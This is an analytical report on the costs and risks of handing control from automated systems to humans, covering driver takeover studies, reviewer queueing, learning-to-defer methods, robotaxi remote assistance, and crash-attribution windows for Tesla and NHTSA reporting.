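Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers regain control better when they expect the handover. After the regular switch-offs, drivers kept their eyes more steadily on the road and made more of the small corrections that keep a car in its lane. Their lane position also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.27 metres against 0.51, but this difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also mixes the effects of surprise and inattention, because on the irregular drive the automation switched off in response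 to the driver looking away. Those drivers would probably have done worse even if they had known when it would happen.

The participants had all used the same simulator and automation in earlier studies, so people new to the system might take longer to settle. The experiment measured unsteady steering but didn't test whether drivers could avoid a sudden hazard during those 40 seconds. An evaluator can use the result to decide how long to keep observing after a handover, but not to calculate how many extra crashes the handover causes.

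### Noticing the road and being ready to drive

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) used 466 takeovers from the Delft experiment to test whether situation awareness or spare capacity better explains how drivers respond. Situation awareness is how well a driver perceives and understands the surrounding traffic and anticipates what will happen next. Spare capacity is the difference between what the driver can do and what the task demands.

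The team first predicted each response from the driver's age, experience, driving style and similar characteristics. They then added measures of situation awareness or spare capacity, taken from questionnaires and eye-tracking, and checked how much the prediction error fell.

| Response | Reduction in error from situation awareness | Reduction in error from spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button to take control | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
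| First look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Driver's own rating of the risk | 13.0% | 25.9% |

Drivers with better situation awareness looked up and pressed the button sooner. Spare capacity mattered more for how soon they began to control the car deliberately and how risky the takeover felt. An alert that gets drivers to look at the road faster may therefore do little for a driver who finds the traffic overwhelming.

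Drivers rated their spare capacity after each takeover, so some may have given lower ratings because they had just responded late, which could explain part of the link between the two. A car also couldn't use these ratings to choose a time budget, because it has to issue the request before they exist. Even with all the measures included, predictions of takeover time had a typical error of 1.1 seconds. A budget that adapts to each driver would need a buffer for errors of that size, and probably for larger errors with drivers in unfamiliar situations.

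### What UN Regulation No. 157 allows

The United Nations regulation gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car may begin to stop itself, except after a severe failure. Mercedes-Benz also gives drivers ten seconds, as Liang and colleagues note. At the top speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in that time.

A ten-second limit is longer than nearly all the mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, but much shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds that steering took to settle in the experiment by Merat and colleagues. It is therefore a reasonable test of whether a driver has responded, but not of whether they are driving well. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds could still be overcorrecting 20 seconds later, with the automation off.

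Drivers who need more than ten seconds, like the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's study, would find the car already stopping. Stopping is much safer than continuing into the hazard, but on a motorway it creates a risk for the traffic behind. An evaluator should count these stops and give them their own penalty, rather than discard them as failed takeovers.

The regulation also requires the car to suspend any activity on its built-in displays as soon as it issues a request, according to UNECE, the UN commission that publishes it. This should help a driver who is watching a film on the dashboard, but not one who is holding a phone or a book. Handheld devices are among the strongest causes of delay in the research, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use them at all where urgent takeovers are possible.

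### Road data and the limits of simulators

Takeovers on real roads look much faster than those in simulators. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the mostly simulator-based studies.

We can learn little about ordinary owners from this comparison, because the people on the road were test drivers whose job was to watch the car and step in. Many simulator participants were reading, watching videos or doing memory tasks. The driver's role alone might affect takeover time: for an urgent request with a sound alert, Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicts 2.15 seconds at Level 3 and 1.62 seconds at Level 2, where drivers have to monitor the road. Test drivers, who watch the road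 as a full-time job, could plausibly be faster still.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers in simulators may be ordinary, but they know that a crash won't hurt them. They may therefore feel less pressure to respond quickly, which would make simulator times too long. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are more reliable for showing which conditions slow people down than for estimating exact times.

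Other features of these experiments probably make the measured takeover times shorter than they would be on the road. In the Delft experiment, participants practised for ten minutes, knew that they should take over immediately, and received each request within 30 to 60 seconds of the automation starting. A commuter might go for weeks without an urgent request, then get one after an hour of uneventful driving. Zhang and colleagues couldn't estimate the effect of time spent in automation because researchers often didn't report it. They also had too little information on drowsiness.

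Trust may grow over that time as well. The RAC Foundation's *The future of autonomous driving requires support for driver* describes a study in which people used a Level 3 vehicle for simulated everyday commuting over an extended period. Gary Burnett of the University of Nottingham said the results showed that drivers were likely to trust the technology highly and that they valued the time it freed up. Drivers who make full use of that time are likely to be holding something or looking away when a takeover request comes.

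Nobody can yet say whether these biases cancel out. A better estimate would need a long uneventful drive before each driver's first request, a record of every driver who failed to respond, and at least a minute of driving data after each takeover. Such a study would be expensive because each driver can provide only one response to a first request. The Delft design gets up to nine takeovers from each of its 57 drivers, but a study of first requests would need more than 500 drivers to collect as many takeovers.

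## What does it cost to keep a fallback available?

Employers have to pay moderators, fraud analysts and remote assistants to stand by for thousands of posts, applications or cars, whether or not a case arrives. The driver of an automated car stands by for only one vehicle and is unpaid. Each handoff also interrupts the person's other work, delays the case, and requires time to understand the case and decide.

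Keeping a reviewer available costs more than the time they spend on cases. Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour and needs five minutes per case. Each case takes $3.33 of labour, but the employer pays for the whole hour, which comes to $6.67 per case if six arrive and $40 if only one does. A trigger that halves the number of handoffs therefore saves nothing on wages until the employer can schedule fewer reviewer hours. The reviewer could do other work between cases, but handoffs would then interrupt that work.

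### What an interruption costs

Even very short interruptions can cause errors. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary interruptions can derail the train of thought*, occasionally interrupted people who were repeating a fixed sequence of steps. After interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds, people lost their place twice as often as usual, and after interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, three times as often. Other kinds of errors did not increase.

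Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found a different effect in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*. People interrupted during office work finished it faster, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since someone answering emails can reread the thread, while someone halfway through a sequence of steps has to remember their place.

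Both costs are easy to miss when evaluating a trigger. If a radiologist interrupts one scan to read a deferred one and then overlooks something on the first, the error is in neither the cases the model kept nor the cases it deferred. To find such errors, a hospital would have to compare the radiologist's other work on days with many handoffs and days with few.

### Why waiting time rises so steeply

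Suppose a system defers 5% of its cases to one reviewer, who takes five minutes per case on average. If cases arrive at random and review times vary in the way that simple queueing models assume, then

**average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u),**

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. The wait grows so quickly because a reviewer can't save up idle minutes for a later rush, and a busy reviewer has few spare minutes in which to clear a backlog.

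Now suppose that each handoff prevents $10 of expected error and uses $4 of labour, and that each hour of waiting costs $6.

| Cases reaching the model per hour | Deferred per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait | Net gain per handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6 | 50% | 5 min | $5.50 |
| 192 | 9.6 | 80% | 20 min | $4.00 |
| 216 | 10.8 | 90% | 45 min | $1.50 |
| 228 | 11.4 | 95% | 95 min | −$3.50 |

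The trigger, the model and the reviewer are the same in every row. Traffic less than doubles, but the wait becomes 19 times as long and the handoffs start to lose money. At 240 cases an hour, the reviewer would never catch up.

The averages also leave out the delay that each extra case causes for the cases behind it. When the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, one more deferred case adds about 120 minutes of waiting, 20 for itself and 100 for others. That waiting costs $12, twice the $6 that the handoff is worth before waiting is counted. The system should therefore defer fewer cases at this load, even though its handoffs still gain $4 each on average.

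When reviewers are busy 90% of the time, a case waits just over three minutes on average if ten of them share a queue, compared with 45 minutes if one works alone. A small specialist team therefore needs more slack than a large general one to keep waits equally short.

### A trigger that takes account of the queue

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, design a handoff trigger that takes the human review queue into account. In their model, an AI system immediately decides whether a new post stays up, and it may also send the post for review. The AI's decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post, so a harmful post left up keeps doing harm while it waits. The review is worthless if people have already stopped looking at the post.

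Lykouris and Weng point out that the pair of fixed thresholds platforms often use ignores how many reviewers are working and how many posts are already waiting. Their rule is to send a post for review when

**weight × expected harm per period from the AI's decision × remaining periods of viewing ≥ number of similar posts waiting.**

The left side estimates what a review could save, and the right side is a proxy for the delay that one more post would cause. With a weight of 0.03 and the figures from one of their simulations, the system would accept a borderline post if at most five similar posts were waiting, and a clearer post if at most one was.

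In that simulation, people view each post for up to 500 periods. Borderline posts arrive at 0.4 per period. Reviewers can handle 0.45 per period for 4,000 periods, then 0.1 for the next 1,000, and the cycle repeats. If the system always sends borderline posts for review, the queue grows by about 300 posts in each slow stretch and shrinks by about 200 in each fast one. Reviewers soon spend their time on posts that nobody is viewing any more.

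The queue-aware rule kept losses close to those of an idealised system with the same capacity and no waiting. The fixed rules did much worse, as did a rule that adjusted to the known arrival and staffing rates but not to the actual queue. The losses from ignoring the queue grew roughly in proportion to how long people viewed each post.

These results are based on the assumption that reviewers are always right, so they isolate the harm caused by delay. Including the human errors measured in other studies would make each review less valuable and justify a shorter queue.

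Reviews also supply the labels from which the AI learns, so a system that reviews only the most valuable cases now can fail to learn about the rest. In a second simulation, one type of post was harmful 95% of the time, but a simpler learning rule never sent any for review because another type always seemed more urgent, so the AI never learned that these posts were harmful. Lykouris and Weng correct this by reserving one place in the queue for posts whose labels would teach the AI most.

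### Assigning fraud cases to a team

Another way to handle limited capacity is to give each person a quota. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, do this with a method called DeCCaF. It has three parts:

- A classifier estimates the chance that an application to open a bank account is fraudulent.
- A second model estimates the chance that each analyst would judge that application correctly.
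- A solver takes a batch of cases, such as a day's work, and looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions that respects everyone's quota.

The second model learns from past cases that were each judged by only one analyst, which is the kind of record a bank is likely to have. Many earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every training case.

Assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than giving each case to the best available person. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and a 90% chance on the second, while Ben has a 90% chance on the first and a 60% chance on the second. If Ana takes the first case because she is better at it, Ben gets the second and the pair can expect 1.55 correct decisions, compared with 1.80 if they swap.

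Missing a fraud is also worse than rejecting an honest customer, so Alves and colleagues give more weight to cases where a mistake costs more when they train both models. They tested three cost ratios on a public dataset of one million synthetic applications modelled on real ones, with a fraud rate of 1.1%. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the classifier and nine simulated analysts each handled about a tenth of the alerts. The results below are costs per 100 alerts, measured in missed frauds.

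| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a missed fraud, in wrongful rejections | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Best available analyst or classifier | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
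| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4% in misclassification cost. In the first row, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, beating it in only 56% of 25 test variations. At that cost ratio, the model of the analysts' abilities ranked their chances of being right less accurately than a coin toss, so it gave the solver little useful information.

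The table leaves out the analysts' pay. In the second row, DeCCaF saves the equivalent of 1.18 missed frauds per 100 alerts compared with the classifier alone, and people read about 90 of those alerts. If a missed fraud costs $500, each human review saves about $6.60. A bank whose analysts cost more than that per alert, including their idle time, would save money by using the classifier alone. Leaving out pay doesn't affect the comparison with random assignment, because the analysts' workload is the same in both.

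Specialised assignment can also distort how managers judge their staff. A very good analyst may receive the hardest cases and end up with the worst record. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also show whether their abilities had changed.

### Fatigue

A quota limits how many cases a person gets but doesn't account for how their performance changes over a shift. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark in which a simulated person warms up over the first few deferred cases and then tires. Cases that the model keeps don't tire the person. The team also trained a trigger, FALCON, that uses the number of cases already handed over, so it can save the person for cases where help is most valuable.

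The main tests used sessions of 200 images from a 100-class set, on which the classifier alone was 65% accurate. The figures below are system accuracy averaged over all coverage levels. The standard trigger is Mozannar and Sontag's joint training method.

| Simulated person | Standard trigger | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| Tires normally | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases | 66.8% | 72.4% |

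The standard trigger loses 11.5 percentage points when the person tires rapidly rather than staying accurate. Most of that loss is unavoidable, since a tired person makes more mistakes under any trigger. FALCON loses seven points, and its lead over the standard trigger grows from just over one point when the person barely tires to nearly six when the person tires rapidly.

The rate of decline is an assumption, and the fastest rate is deliberately extreme. For a more realistic curve, Zhang and colleagues used a 1997 experiment on mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, though the people were still simulated. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session, so it can't show whether a ten-minute break would help as much as a better trigger.

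### Remote help for robotaxis

Companies that run driverless cars keep staff on duty to help when a car is unsure what to do. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, or at most 1.8 minutes of agents' time per ride, including the time they spend waiting. If an agent costs $30 an hour, keeping agents on duty costs under 90 cents a ride. This excludes other staff, such as roadside crews.

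The cost per request is unknown because Waymo does not publish how many requests its agents answer. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles receive help. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven refused to say. Without a request count, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's 70 agents are nearly idle or close to the point where waits start to climb. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but those percentages can't be used to work out how many interactions there were.

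Waymo says its agents advise the cars but do not drive them. The car sends a question, keeps driving itself while it waits, and can reject the answer. An agent may check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. A count of all requests would therefore exaggerate how much the cars depend on people, though an agent may have spent time on a request before the car resolved it. The useful figures would be how many requests agents answered, how often their answers changed what the car did, and how often those answers were wrong.

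A self-driving car can act on a remote agent's wrong advice even when it is able to refuse it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. One incident can't establish how often such errors happen.

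Latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent, has received more attention than it deserves. Waymo gives a median of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. These figures exclude the time to assign the request, look at the scene and choose an answer. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter, and the agents have to understand each scene from scratch because they don't watch any car continuously. If the exchange takes ten seconds, moving an agent from abroad to the United States would save about 0.2 seconds. The senator's office cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but that research concerns people who steer from a distance. For advice, a better measure would be the time from request to answer, including the slowest 1% of cases and the busiest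 hours.

The companies' replies give some idea of the standing cost. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day and night shifts to support driverless trucks around the clock. May Mobility's assistants take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, plus lunch, so they work six hours and 55 minutes of an 8.25-hour day. Keeping one person at the desk throughout that day would take about 1.2 people. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, and Waymo recertifies its own every six months.

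Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. This last measure keeps the queue short by turning away passengers. An evaluator should count those lost rides as a cost of the fallback, even though no handoff took place.

### When people rarely practise

As a handoff trigger improves, the people it defers to get less practice and more unusual cases. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied a similar problem in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next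 and recognising instrument failures. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. Testing only whether a human fallback can still operate the controls could therefore miss the skills most likely to fade.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared 1,443 patients but did not randomise them, so differences between patients or in workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors had also been working alongside the AI, whereas someone who only waits for it to hand over cases gets even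 less practice.

An employer can keep people in practice with simulated cases or by sending them some cases the model could have handled itself. The second option takes review time, but it shows how well people do on ordinary work and gives them a reason to stay alert between difficult cases. An evaluator should measure the fallback's accuracy again some months after launch, because people tested at launch still have the skills they built when they handled every case.

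## Who is charged for a crash that follows a handoff?

In October 2021, a test car operated by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. A rounding error had shut down its driving software no more than 2.5 seconds earlier, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Because the software was off at impact, a count of crashes "with the system on" would omit it.

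Evaluators account for crashes that follow a handoff by using an attribution window, a period after the handoff during which a crash still counts against the automated system. A short window leaves out some crashes that the system's actions led to, while a long one includes crashes that drivers cause on their own, such as by running a red light half a minute after taking over.

### Control released just before impact

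Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating why Teslas using Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes.

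By June 2022, investigators had studied 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) records that Autopilot stopped controlling the car, on average, less than one second before the first impact. Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, although all had their hands on the wheel.

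Less than a second is far too short for a handover, since drivers in experiments take 2.7 seconds on average to make a first input. A rule that counted only crashes with Autopilot on at impact could still have attributed many of these crashes to the driver. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes, and a system may also disengage when it detects something it can't handle, so the timing doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to avoid blame.

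NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
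- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved apparent misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. For 109 of the crashes into something ahead, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and at least ten in 19, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on braking, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

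Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to drivers. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, it opened another to check whether the recall had worked.

### Five seconds or thirty

Tesla now publishes crash rates for a more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It counts a crash against FSD if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. The company explains in its *Article 39* dashboard, which presents safety evidence to European regulators, that this window allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. The rule would also cover crashes like the 16 described above, in which the software stopped controlling the car shortly before impact.

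Tesla uses the same cut-off when it rates its customers' own driving. Its *Safety Score* leaves out the time when FSD is on and the first five seconds after it goes off, so the driver becomes fully responsible only after that.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report a crash if it was serious enough and the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. For Level 2 systems, a crash is serious enough if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA justifies the 30 seconds by the time a handoff takes and by possible "mode confusion", in which drivers are unsure whether they or the car are in control. The 111 drivers who switched off Autopilot's steering by accident may have had this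 problem, because the cruise control stayed on.

The two windows serve different purposes. NHTSA uses the reports as an early warning of defects and estimates that a company needs about two hours to prepare each one. A long window makes sense for a reporting rule because an irrelevant report takes little time to prepare, while a missing one could hide a defect. But it doesn't follow that every crash in those 30 seconds belongs in FSD's crash rate.

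In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected to Tesla's shorter, five-second window in a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), and asked whether the agency had evaluated it. They argued that dangerous behaviour by the software can force a driver to disengage it moments before a crash. But both windows include a takeover that late, and they differ only when the software was disengaged between 5 and 30 seconds before the crash.

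The safety engineer Phil Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, had already criticised the five-second rule because drivers can take much longer to respond to an unexpected danger. The objection is strong when the software disengages by itself or the driver switches it off by accident. It is weaker when a driver is slow to intervene while FSD is still on, because the five seconds don't start until FSD goes off. A driver who takes over deliberately may also crash more than five seconds later, since steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle in the simulator experiment discussed earlier.

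### How much does the choice change the crash rate?

Nobody appears to have published FSD's crash rate under both rules, although Tesla could probably calculate it from its own records. NHTSA is considering how long the window should be as it turns the reporting order into a permanent regulation, and has asked for more data and research.

The table compares major crash rates for FSD and for people driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. It uses Tesla's North American figures for January to October 2025 and counts a crash as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deployed. The last column shows how many crashes the longer window would have to move from the manual count to the FSD count to make the two rates equal, the point at which Tesla's conclusion would change.

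| Type of road | FSD crashes | FSD rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles | Crashes that would have to move (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 104 |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 59 |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 151 |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 32 |

On local roads, the longer window would have to add about two-thirds as many crashes as Tesla already counts, and a larger proportion elsewhere. The closest evidence on timing comes from NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, which analyzed in detail 55 crashes that followed an accidental steering override and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. If the other 12 all happened between 5 and 30 seconds after it, the longer window would add 28% to the five-second count. The same increase in FSD's highway crashes would reduce its advantage over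 manual driving there from 45% to about 28%. This estimate is rough because it applies the timing of one type of Autopilot crash to FSD.

Koopman's objection to the baseline makes a larger difference. Tesla's November 2025 report gave 8.9 million miles per major crash for FSD, about six times its estimate of 1.5 million for the average US vehicle. The average US vehicle is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. Tesla's own figure for manually driven Teslas with those features is five million miles, which reduces FSD's advantage to 1.8 times.

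Tesla's national baseline also includes vehicles in crashes where at least one vehicle needed towing, even if no airbag deployed, while Tesla counts its own crashes as major only if a restraint deployed. Tesla says the towing data are the closest match among the federal sources it considered, and that the most direct comparison is within its own fleet. The senators reply that federal data on airbag deployments would have allowed a closer match.

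Even the comparison within Tesla's fleet doesn't isolate the effect of FSD, because drivers choose when to use it. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for traffic density, weather or time of day. Koopman cites reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. If a driver takes over in the glare and crashes 20 seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. The easy miles before the handoff then count as FSD miles and the hard ones after it as manual miles, which makes manual driving look worse by comparison.

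Some crashes go uncounted under either window. Tesla's automatic reporting needs a mobile connection and a working antenna, and a severe crash can destroy the antenna. NHTSA found crashes involving Autopilot that Tesla's automatic reports had missed. Koopman noted in November 2025 that NHTSA was also investigating whether Tesla had reported crashes properly.

### Separating the handoff from ordinary driving

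A longer window also picks up crashes that would have happened without any automation. If handoffs had no effect on risk, an evaluator would expect

**unrelated crashes = number of handoffs × miles driven in each window × ordinary crash rate per mile.**

At 65 mph, a car travels 0.54 miles in 30 seconds. Suppose FSD's highway drivers took over once every ten miles during the 1,206 million miles in Tesla's data. They would have driven about 65 million miles in the 30-second periods after those takeovers. At the manual rate of 0.213 crashes per million miles, we would expect about 14 major crashes even if the handoffs were harmless. A five-second window would include only about two. If drivers took over every mile, the 30-second window would include about 139, almost as many as all the highway crashes that Tesla attributes to FSD.

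The excess crashes after handoffs are the observed crashes minus the expected ones. They include crashes caused by dangers that the software left for the driver and crashes caused by mistakes that the driver made because of the sudden change. Both kinds count against the system as a whole, so an evaluator doesn't have to divide the blame between software and driver. NHTSA also examines individual crashes because a regulator looking for a defect has to make that division.

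The subtraction works only if the ordinary crash rate is right for the places where handoffs happen. Drivers may take over mainly at exits, at road works and in heavy traffic, where they would crash more often than average anyway. Subtracting an average rate would then make handoffs look more dangerous than they are. With a suitable rate, a company could publish the excess for windows of 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds, so that readers could see when the added risk fades without agreeing on one window.

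### Do takeovers cause crashes?

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) presents an NHTSA analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. Each crash involved a vehicle whose automated driving system had been on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds. Unlike FSD, these systems are designed to drive without supervision, but many of the vehicles carried a safety driver during testing.

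Of the 1,437 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, the share with no safety driver rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. Espeland links the increase in driverless crashes to the increase in miles these vehicles travel. The yearly percentages suggest that the system was no longer engaged at impact in roughly a third of the crashes with a safety driver. Counting only crashes with the system on at impact would omit about 130. Espeland doesn't report how many of those a five-second window would include.

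The analysis also separates sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction according to which one struck the other.

| Safety driver and system at impact | Test vehicle struck the other | Other vehicle struck it | Share in which test vehicle was striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety driver | 8 | 234 | 3% |
| Safety driver, system engaged | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| Safety driver, intentionally disengaged | 8 | 16 | 33% |
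| Safety driver, system not engaged | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The test vehicle was the striking party in eight of 24 sideswipes after an intentional disengagement, compared with one of 30 when a safety driver was present and the system was engaged. The groups are small, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The share is ten times as high after a disengagement, which does not necessarily mean that taking over makes a driver ten times as likely to hit someone.

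The crash figures don't show that takeovers are dangerous, because drivers tend to take over when something is already going wrong. Suppose safety drivers take over 1,000 times as their cars drift towards a vehicle in the next lane, and they prevent 992 collisions. The crash data would include only the eight failures, recorded as sideswipes after a takeover, so the takeovers would look dangerous even though they had prevented more than 99% of the collisions.

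A crash can follow a takeover even when the danger arose before it, as one backing crash in the presentation shows. An automated car had stopped in a car park because another vehicle was reversing towards it. The operator took over and reversed to get out of the way, but the other vehicle kept coming and hit the front of the car.

Some takeovers probably cause crashes, for example when a startled driver swerves into the next lane. To find out how often, investigators would need to know how many takeovers ended safely and what the software would have done without them. Waymo tried to estimate the latter by simulation. Espeland presents the figures as descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims based on them.

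### Why disengagement rates are a poor measure

Counting handoffs may seem simpler than interpreting the crashes that follow them. California did this for years by requiring companies testing automated vehicles to report each disengagement. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the automation because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced that its latest annual reports covered more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026).

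A company can have a low disengagement rate because its software is good, its roads are easy or its drivers are slow to intervene. It could lower the rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. The rate also counts a harmless precautionary takeover the same as one that saves a life.

Suppose company A's safety drivers take over every 1,000 miles, and one in 2,000 takeovers prevents a crash. Company B's safety drivers take over every 10,000 miles, and one in 50 takeovers prevents a crash. B's disengagement rate is a tenth of A's, but its drivers prevent a crash every 500,000 miles, compared with every two million for A. Without safety drivers, B's cars would have four times as many of these crashes per mile.

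California ended disengagement reports in rules it adopted in April 2026. In California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department explains that commenters wanted to avoid burdensome reporting of "routine, non-safety deactivations". According to the California State Assembly's summary, companies must now report:

- system failures that make a test driver take over;
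- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it;
- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, for vehicles with testing permits;
- total miles travelled.

The immobilisation reports should be especially useful for measuring the delay and disruption that handoffs cause. They must include how many minutes the car stood still before a person drove it and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Under the old rules, the department often learned of such stops only from social media and news reports.

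The new category of system failures may also omit some important takeovers. It covers malfunctions that prevent the software from driving reliably. If software that is working as designed misjudges a cyclist's path and the test driver intervenes, the company may conclude that nothing malfunctioned. Under the old rule, the company would have had to report the takeover if it was necessary for safety.

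### Crash counts without miles

NHTSA's crash reports are also limited because companies don't have to say how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. By June 2026, California had 1,352 reported crashes involving automated vehicles, Arizona had 435 and Texas had 237, according to the California State Assembly. These counts don't show which state's roads are riskiest for automated vehicles, because companies may drive more in California. Similarly, a company with 100 crashes could be much safer than one with 20 if the first drove 50 million miles and the second two million, which would be two crashes per million miles compared with ten.

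The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road type and operating conditions. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order. It said that doing so would change the programme's focus and increase the burden on companies, and that it can request the figures during an investigation. It also said the order is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. That is reasonable for an early-warning system, but without mileage the public cannot check companies' claims about their crash rates.

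California's new rules should help, because companies must report both miles and crashes for vehicles in testing and in commercial service. But measuring the risk that follows a handoff also requires the number of handoffs, and California has just stopped collecting its closest approximation of that number.

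## What does a trigger learn when training puts the wrong price on deferral?

Developers who leave the cost of handoffs out of an evaluation often leave it out of training too. The trigger then learns to hand over any case on which the fallback is even slightly better than the model. Adding the cost back is hard because some common training methods damage the model when that cost is high.

### The learning-to-defer loss

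A training loss is a number that measures how badly a system does on its training cases, and training adjusts the system to reduce it. Madras and colleagues proposed a loss for the whole system, including the fallback. Written so that every term is a cost, it is

**loss = sum over training cases of [(1 − s) × L_M + s × (L_F + γ)].**

Here s is 1 if the trigger hands the case over and 0 if the model keeps it, L_M and L_F are the model's and the fallback's losses on the case, and γ is a fixed penalty for each handoff. A kept case adds L_M to the total, and a deferred case adds L_F + γ.

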